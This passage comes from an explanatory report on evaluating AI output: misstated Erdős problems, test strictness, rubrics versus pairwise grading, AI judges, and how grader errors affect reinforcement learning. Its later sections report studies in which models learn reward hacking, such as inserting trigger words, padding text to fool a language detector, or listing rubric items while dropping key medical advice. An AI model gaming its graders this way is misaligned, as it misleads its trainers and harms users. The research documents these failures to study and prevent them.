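Problems written in English can have the same fault. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which a website now collects. In December 2025, researchers led by Google DeepMind had an AI agent try the 700 that the site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that the agent's own checker picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

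| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask. That share is so high partly because the intended problems were hard. An unintended reading often makes a problem trivial, so an agent that can solve few of the intended problems will get most of its successes from the misstated ones.

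Most of the misreadings involved terms with several accepted meanings, and the researchers had not given the agent the website's definitions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. By this report's definitions, many of the 50 were broken tasks rather than grading errors, but counting them as solved Erdős problems would still have been seriously misleading.

Problem 728 shows how much one missing condition can matter. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n, for a given constant C. Both a and b must also be larger than a given fraction of n. As written, setting both a and b equal to n easily solves the problem for large n. The two products are then identical, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n.

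*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, repaired the statement by limiting a + b to n plus a larger multiple of log n, which rules out the easy answer for large n. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early AI proof had settled one version of the vague problem, but nobody was sure that it was the right one. People on the website's forum first had to agree on the intended version. A user then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt its argument to that version, and this led to a full solution.

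Even a correct answer to the right problem may not be the new, significant result mathematicians hoped for. Feng and colleagues found that nine of the 13 intended problems already had solutions in the literature. Their experts judged that none of the other four results would make a research paper on its own. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, similarly cautions that an obscure problem isn't necessarily difficult.

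AI has since solved much more important problems, so critics now question the purpose of solving them rather than their difficulty. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A machine-checked proof that no person can follow would pass every test of correctness but give them little of the understanding they value. It would still establish that the theorem is true, and mathematicians could then look for a clearer argument.

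### What stricter tests would cost

An evaluator could catch more bad work by testing more details, but any detail that the task did not require may also rule out valid solutions. Suppose a stricter test suite lowers the false-positive rate from 15% to 5% and raises the false-negative rate from 2% to 10%. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would change these verdicts:

| True success rate | Deficient attempts newly rejected | Valid attempts newly rejected |
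|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 24 |
| 60% | 40 | 48 |
| 90% | 10 | 72 |

The stricter tests are worth using on a weak model, but not on a strong one unless accepting bad work is much more harmful than rejecting good work. As models improve, a benchmark that needed stricter tests when it came out may need more lenient ones a few years later.

The real cases also show that adding tests might reject valid work. If SWE-bench Verified had adopted all of PatchDiff's tests, it would have rejected the 22 wrong patches in Wang and colleagues' sample, but also the four correct ones and the 51 that nobody could judge. The problem can be worse when AI writes the tests. In the audit with the automated attacker, a model wrote new tests to repair the weak suites, and Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

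The best tests to add are those for behavior that the task or the existing software already requires. Running the rest of a project's own tests is an easy improvement, because they check things that worked before the agent started. A few of them still need to be left out because they check for things like stray spaces at the ends of lines. In the Matplotlib case, the task's author could specify what should happen to the canvas and test it, or accept both patches. The correction to Erdős Problem 728 similarly excluded the trivial answer without favoring any method of proof.

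## Whether quality can be divided into criteria, and what to do when readers disagree

A rubric works only if someone can write down what makes a piece of work good, and if adding up the parts gives the quality of the whole. Chen and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of a rubric, whose criteria should be explicit and independent of one another. Both seem reasonable for a list of facts that a report must contain, but critics doubt that they hold for a legal brief or a short story, where an experienced reader may recognize quality that nobody could have listed beforehand.

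Part of the dispute is about arithmetic. Suppose a speaker at a retirement party can adopt a solemn or a joking tone, and can tell sad or funny stories. A solemn speech with sad stories works, and so does a joking speech with funny ones, but the two mixtures fall flat. Now let a rubric award *a* points for a joking tone and *b* points for funny stories:

| Tone | Stories | Works? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
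| Joking | Funny | Yes | a + b |
| Solemn | Sad | Yes | 0 |
| Joking | Sad | No | a |
| Solemn | Funny | No | b |

Whatever *a* and *b* are, the two good speeches together earn as many points as the two bad ones, so the rubric can't rank both good speeches above both bad ones. Adding a criterion that the tone should suit the stories solves the problem. Defenders of rubrics can argue that a quality seen only in the whole is a criterion nobody has written yet. But a grader has to consider the whole speech to apply the new criterion, and whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the problem.

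### Thirty legal tasks graded both ways

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys grade legal work by both methods. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task was to write an email explaining to a client what a merger agreement forbids between signing and closing. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

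The researchers wanted a standard of quality that did not depend on either grading method, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an excellent, good or intermediate level. Each level covered six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level. The 51 attorneys, who had a median of ten years' experience, then graded some tasks with the rubric and others by picking the better answer in each pair, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

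| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-level answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The 0.908 figure looks much better than 66.9% because it pools all the judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each judgment is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Even when averaged, rubric scores put two levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of the tasks, and the two answers earned the same points on any single criterion about three quarters of the time.

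These rubrics clearly did worse than pairwise comparison, but that doesn't show that quality can't be divided into criteria. The attorneys who compared pairs judged whole answers, but they also had a second answer to look at, and people may find comparing easier than scoring, whatever they are asked to look for. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would also need attorneys who score whole answers one at a time and attorneys who compare answers criterion by criterion.

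The results by seniority also fit poorly with the idea that experienced readers sense what a rubric misses. Attorneys with at least 20 years in practice preferred the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the difference could be due to chance. They may also have had good reasons to disagree with the intended ranking, since an instruction to write an excellent answer does not guarantee one.

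### How much of the result was length

The intended levels were also hard to separate from length, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A program that only counted words would have recovered the intended order far better than the attorneys did.

Yang and colleagues investigated this with 300 repeat comparisons. Attorneys saw an excellent answer they had judged before, but the weaker answer beside it was now a new version, written to be longer than the excellent one. They had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now they preferred it 43.7% of the time. Suppose that length adds *L* points to the excellent answer's win rate when it is longer and subtracts *L* when it is shorter, while all its other advantages add *Q*:

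50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an *L* of 13.3 and a *Q* of 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. However, nobody regraded the new pairs with the rubrics. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length.

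### An order without a pass mark

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers is good enough to send to a client, and the win rates in *GDPval* have the same limitation. Nagl makes a similar objection to pairwise comparison in exams, where a grade has to mean the same thing when the other candidates change. German law also entitles candidates to reasons for their grades. An examiner could add a barely passing answer to every batch and pass the work that beats it. Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons that combine fixed reference answers like this with reasons given on each criterion.

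His review also describes a study more favorable to rubrics, which used 205 student answers from four final exams at US law schools. When GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for a more open prompt. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric did no better. Nagl suggests that the results differ from those of *JudgmentBench* because real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and a rubric captures that well. The study's design does give rubrics one advantage, since the professor presumably had the same criteria in mind when grading.

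Rubrics can also reduce disagreement among human graders. In a German mock exam marked on an 18-point scale, the spread of marks was 5.25 points among graders without a marking scheme and 2.94 points among those with one.

In a more worrying case from Poland, researchers gave an AI judge three AI-written rulings from an exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. The judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

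Three rulings are too few to estimate an error rate, and the judge may be at fault rather than the criteria. But the case is a good reason to let a fatal error cap the total score, as a forbidden action does in *Claw-Eval*. Nagl recommends defining fatal errors before grading starts, though nobody has checked whether that would have caught these three. For high-stakes work, it seems sensible to use the rubric to find what is missing and have an expert read the whole piece before it passes.

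### Counting shared words

The early automatic measures of writing avoided the dispute by counting words. BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference translation. ROUGE usually works the other way round, measuring the share of the reference that reappears in the output. Suppose the reference summary is "The company cut 200 jobs in March":

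| Summary | True? | Reference words matched |
|---|---|---|
| In March, the firm laid off 200 people. | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| The company added 200 jobs in March. | No | 6 of 7 |

The false summary scores higher because it copies the reference's wording. Adding a second reference, "The firm laid off 200 workers in March", raises the true summary's score, since the true summary matches seven of the eight words in that reference. The false one still matches six of the seven words in the first reference, so it scores almost as high. More references help only with wording that someone has already thought of, and nobody could collect all the good versions of a long essay.

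Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21. In a set of case analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

### Trained writers and other readers

Readers who care about quality don't all want the same thing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words that expert writers and AI models wrote in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Two groups, 28 writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 college-educated general readers, chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The models first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works.

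| Chose the AI excerpt for writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI working from a prompt | about 27% | about 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 58% | 70% |

(The study reports the first row as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which correspond to these shares.) The models are from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to how well AI writes now. It is more useful as a warning about combining different readers' judgments. In a mixed panel, the prompted AI would win if fewer than about a quarter of the readers were trained writers, and lose otherwise.

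The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers reached 0.41 on the quality of the prompted excerpts, and the general readers reached 0.08. The higher agreement may reflect shared taste rather than better judgment, since the trained readers had similar training and came from the same group that had written the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own. The general readers weren't simply guessing, because they preferred the prompted AI too consistently for chance to explain it.

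*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports the idea that readers want different things. Its 101 annotators, who included critics, students and lay readers, had judged 1,471 stories in five earlier datasets. The researchers used features such as sentence length and coherence to model what each person preferred, and found two profiles. Most experts valued rhetorical variety and the development of themes, while most non-experts valued readability and rich language.

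Experts' standards can shift too. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers learned that they had preferred AI text to human writing. Some then questioned their criteria for good writing, and many shifted their focus from aesthetic quality to the writer's process and intention. This is a problem both for judging by separate criteria and for judging the work as a whole, because the writers revised their criteria after the fact and also stopped trusting their overall judgment.

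### AI judges of stories, and a fair human baseline

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, picked the preferred story 73% of the time. Models trained on nearly 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%.

WritingPreferenceBench is a harder test because it removes easy clues to which text is better. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the two texts in each pair are similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. The benchmark's preferences come from scores on specific criteria. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a shared rubric, then scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

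*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 14 AI judges matched those preferences 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would achieve 50%. The best judge reached 68.7% on English texts, which is closer to the *LitBench* result. OpenAI's o3 was right on 72.0% of the poetry pairs but only 21.7% of the scriptwriting pairs. Unless the sample of scripts was very small, 21.7% is too low to be the result of guessing, so o3 was systematically choosing the less preferred script.

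None of these percentages means much unless we know how often an individual reader would match the same labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this comparison can go wrong. In one of its datasets, six people rated how well 400 short messages explained the reason for a change to a program. On the half of the messages that the raters disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.40, which made GPT-4 seem better than people at rating the messages.

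The comparison is unfair because taking a median smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and chance could explain the remaining difference. Selecting disputed items also puts the raters at a disadvantage, because their own disagreement determines which items count. To show this, the researchers took short code summaries that three people had rated, treated one person as the judge, and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person also appeared superhuman, by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo on the same test.

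Across all items, people did better than the original AI judges on each of the three datasets, though on one the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the original judges. The texts were short and technical, so the gap may differ in size for stories, but the same statistical errors are possible.

### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

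Most datasets have only a few ratings per item, which makes it hard to tell a divided audience from one careless rater. *Artificial Hivemind* has 25 independent ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended queries, and 25 opinions on each of 500 pairs of answers. On some pairs, the opinions were spread almost evenly from "much better" to "much worse".

The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from two AI judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, a model trained for grading. The correlation was weak overall, at 0.305. When they kept only the 80% of answers closest in quality, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on the selection method. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because small random differences decide the order of nearly equal answers. The researchers' practical concern still holds, because a judge that gives two answers very different scores treats one as better even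 when people, on average, rate them about the same.

They also conclude that judges do worse where people disagree, but their own figures are mixed. They measured disagreement in six ways and took the 30 most disputed answers by each measure. The judges' correlation with the average rating on these answers ranged from 0.07 to 0.32, and by one measure it was no lower than on the full set. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a small drop. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.80 for agreement with the annotators' label when three or four of five had chosen it, and 0.755 when only two had. The human score fell much further, from 0.69 to 0.47, which suggests that disputed items are hard for people too.

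*Artificial Hivemind* also measured how much models' answers resemble each other. It converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical lists score 1. Answers to the same query from two models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

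Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Answers to unrelated queries score about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But two answers to the same query typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

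Newer models also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 of these models, and a river appeared in 604. The comparison is thousands of years old, and nobody knows whether people would be more original. The researchers tried to find out, but suspected that most of the "human" answers they received were written by AI.

A grader given one or two answers at a time can't detect this kind of sameness. Each river metaphor might earn a decent mark under any rubric and do reasonably well in a comparison, but an editor who received 604 of them would welcome a different metaphor, such as a thief.

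### Averages, spreads and the right readers

Disagreement is common even among professionals. Experts comparing deliverables for *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, and the maintainers in METR's study would have accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had adopted. *ACORN* (2024) follows Aroyo and Welty's older argument that such disagreement can be informative because it reflects real differences of opinion. One way to check whether it does is to ask the same people again later. If they contradict themselves, the disagreement was at least partly error. An evaluator loses information by treating the minority as mistaken if people stand by their verdicts and divide according to training or purpose.

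*Averaging* works well against random error. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the choice of professor made no difference. If *r* is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of an average over *k* graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 17 professors this gives (17 × 0.58)/(1 + 16 × 0.58), or 0.96, the same value the study found. Another 17 professors like them would have produced nearly the same averages. But all the professors could still be wrong in the same way, and averaging can hide a reasonable minority view. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules did not settle. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched the majority's reading or came close to it, and none reproduced the minority's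 defensible reading.

*Reporting the spread* keeps such views visible. If ten readers all give one story 3 out of 5, while another story gets five 5s and five 1s, both average 3. A literary magazine might want the story that half its readers love, but a company choosing between two versions of a safety manual should avoid the one that half its staff can't follow. The drawback is that every item needs many readers. An AI judge can't yet replace them, because according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the uncertainty in a judge's scores is at best weakly related to how much people disagree. A cheaper option, which He and colleagues recommend, is to report a judge's agreement with people separately for clear and disputed items, alongside a human rater's agreement on the same items.

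*Matching the readers to the audience* deals with disagreement that comes from different needs. The evidence on fiction favors this approach, since a publisher of popular novels and a literary prize committee could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same excerpt. It should also come before the other two approaches, because an average and a spread both depend on who was asked. However, an audience can't judge everything that matters to it. Patients should judge whether an explanation of a medicine is clear, for example, but a pharmacist still has to check the dose.

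## What a grader's errors teach the model trained on it

A grader's mistakes on a benchmark affect only the score, but in reinforcement learning they also change the model. The model gradually stops producing a kind of valid solution if the grader keeps rejecting it, and produces more of a kind of deficient work if the grader keeps accepting it.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each task several times. The grader gives every attempt a reward, often 1 if it accepts the work and 0 if it doesn't. The method then calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which compares its reward with the average for the group:

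advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and the tests accept two of the fixes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted fix has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the six rejected fixes was a valid repair in an unexpected file, it gets the same −0.58 as the broken ones, and the model becomes less likely to try that approach again. If the tests had rejected all eight, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task.

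### Random errors weaken the signal

The simplest case is a grader whose errors are random, so that its false-negative rate *n* and false-positive rate *f* are the same whatever the work looks like. A valid attempt then earns 1 − n on average, and a deficient attempt earns *f*. In a large group with a share *p* of valid attempts, the average reward equals the observed score calculated earlier:

f + pJ, where J = 1 − n − f

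Subtracting the group average from each expected reward gives

valid attempts: (1 − n) − (f + pJ) = (1 − p)J

deficient attempts: f − (f + pJ) = −pJ

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − p and −p. Random errors multiply both by J. A grader that rejects 10% of valid work and accepts 5% of deficient work has a J of 0.85, so 85% of the signal remains before division by the standard deviation.

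If J is positive, valid work gets more reward on average than deficient work, so training makes valid work more likely. If J is zero, the grader accepts both equally often, so its verdicts give no information about whether work is valid. If J is negative, deficient work gets more reward on average, and training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. In their mathematical model, a grader with any positive J eventually produces the same accuracy as a perfect one. Errors only slow the training down, so that it takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems and randomly flipping some of the tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. These are the results after two passes through the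 training problems:

| J | Valid programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The experiment supported the predictions about the sign of J. Even a grader that rejected 70% of valid programs improved the model, while training with a slightly negative J destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Models trained with noisy graders were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they reach the same final accuracy. For a developer with a fixed amount of training, a less accurate grader produces a worse model.

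More training may not close the gap either. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and training then settles where the penalty balances the push from the grader. A smaller J weakens that push, so the model ends up closer to the original. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with such a penalty and a fixed budget in which random grading errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, although an unusual training setting may explain part of the loss.

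Noise also harms some models more than others. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the theory predicts slow improvement at that J of 0.4.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why the two graders with a J of 0.3 in the table produced different results. When a model solves only 13% of problems, a grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs rewards most attempts, and about four in five of those rewards are undeserved. At this success rate, Rad and colleagues' formula gives an average gap in advantage between valid and wrong programs that is about 2.3 times as large with the grader that only makes false rejections. On problems that the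 model solves 90% of the time, the other grader produces the larger gap. Random false positives may therefore do more harm than false rejections mainly while the model is weak.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many of the grading errors described in earlier sections were systematic. The pylint test rejects every fix that lacks a function called get_annotation, and some AI judges favor long answers. A model can learn to avoid or exploit such patterns, which changes the grader's error rates during training.

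In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answer, they could give the grader a particular fault and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% with a correct grader.

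| The grader's fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Improves later, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Improves much later |
| Accepts wrong answers within a set margin | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

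Once the models stopped writing answers in the rejected format, the grader's verdicts were accurate again and normal learning resumed. Accepting near misses did more lasting damage. By about step 50 of 500, the grader was accepting nearly every attempt, so the attempts in each group had the same reward and the models had almost nothing left to learn from.

The difference between the two words is more surprising, since the grader made the same kind of mistake with both. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With "Certainly", the model added the word to the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, while with "python" it began writing code it could not run, followed by a made-up result.

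To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than the group average. Rewarding a common phrase caused a collapse if the phrase was associated with bad answers, and usually a plateau if it was associated with good ones. Rare phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear, because the model was also rewarded for correct work.

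These effects are hard to predict from error rates measured before training. In one test, the researchers halved the margin so that the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, so its J was higher, but the models trained with it were worse. A likely reason is that they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

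### What this means for narrow graders

The grader that rejected English answers is an extreme case of a narrow grader. At first it rejected almost every correct answer, but Qwen's accuracy recovered once it learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead learned to pad its answers with repeated words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

Narrow graders can therefore do harm that accuracy after training doesn't show. As long as the grader accepts some kind of valid solution that the model can find, the model can switch to that kind, but it also learns to avoid all others. An answer in Chinese, for example, isn't much use to someone who asked in English and can't read Chinese. Similarly, a model trained on tests like pylint's might get better at guessing the names the tests require, or at recalling memorized ones, without getting better at fixing bugs.

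If the model can't find a solution that the grader accepts, it learns nothing from the task. Egashira and colleagues note that a grader that rejects everything in one subject would keep the model from improving in that subject. This may be a bigger problem for code than for arithmetic, because changing the format of an arithmetic answer is easy, but an agent may have no way to discover that the tests require a particular function name.

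Arithmetic also can't show what happens when a grader favors one of several good designs, because each problem has only one correct number. The models were small and usually faced one planted fault at a time, whereas a real grader may have many faults that depend on the task. The experiments show that plateaus and collapses can happen, but not how often they do in practice.

Results with real graders are mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to approve answers with a stock opening, such as "Thought Process:". After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase. But training on a set of Python problems with weak tests raised the training score by 8.4 points and barely changed accuracy on new problems. The model did not learn to exploit the tests further.

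Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a grader makes errors than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. This explains most of the apparent contradictions in the research, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none examined grading errors in training agents for long tasks.

### Correct mathematics marked wrong

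*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false negatives, or correct answers marked wrong, in a real answer checker. A model answered problems from a large mathematics dataset, and the checker marked about 226,000 of the answers wrong. Two AI models compared each of these with the reference answer and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of the answers that both models had accepted and judged 199 of them correct. The most common cause of the checker's mistakes was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

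For training, the share of problems with no accepted attempt is more useful than this share of the rejections. Early in one run, the checker rejected every attempt at 50% of the problems, while the AI models rejected every attempt at only 35%. About 15% of the problems therefore gave no training signal even though the model being trained had solved them at least once.

To repair this, Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to take a second look at every answer the checker rejects. This added 6% to the training time. They then trained two models with and without TinyV:

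| Test after training | Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of three other benchmarks | 49.5% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Average of all four | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement came from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other benchmarks, the gain was close to zero for one model and small for the other. However, the researchers graded those benchmarks with the original checker, which may have rejected some correct answers that the models had learned to write from training with TinyV. They had also chosen training problems prone to false negatives, so TinyV would probably help less on a typical set. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody reported how many wrong answers TinyV accepts.

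The overall effect is modest, considering that more than a third of the rejections were wrong. This is consistent with the arithmetic experiments, where false negatives usually slowed training without ruining it.

### More criteria met, but worse answers

Rubrics give a model more ways to earn undeserved points, because every criterion is a separate target. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge applying a rubric to each answer. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but played no part in the training.

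Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

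The same problem appeared on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The training score kept rising in both runs, so it did not reflect the weak-judge model's decline.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted an answer just for being on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

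Even accurate judging did not guarantee better answers. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

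AI judges tend to favor long answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics instead. About 90% of the points rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% depended on whether claims were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. It is relatively easy to list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. Physicians still need to check the panel's overall preferences, since the researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria.

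### Why adding up points can be harmful

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger decline in medicine and tested possible causes. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured *coverage* and *appropriateness* on HealthBench. Coverage is the usual score on each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

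Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

The rubric's incentives were visible before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by naming more items, even if it left out the main advice.

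The researchers blame the usual practice of adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. To test this, they changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up as usual | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
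| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with conditions that void its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the loss. But even the best repair recovered less than 40% of it. Points still add up across groups, and graders can't use a rubric to penalize faults it doesn't cover, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for some of the rest.

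The result also complicates the advice to split bundled criteria. Splitting makes a benchmark's verdicts more precise and gives a judge fewer chances to pass a half-met requirement. In training, however, it lets a model earn reward for the easy part of a requirement without doing the hard part. A rubric that measures a model well may therefore need different scoring in training.

Adding up points harmed some kinds of work but not others. In a comparison of four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in conversation, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but the model may have worked the additional material into the text instead of appending it.

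### Repairs for rubric training

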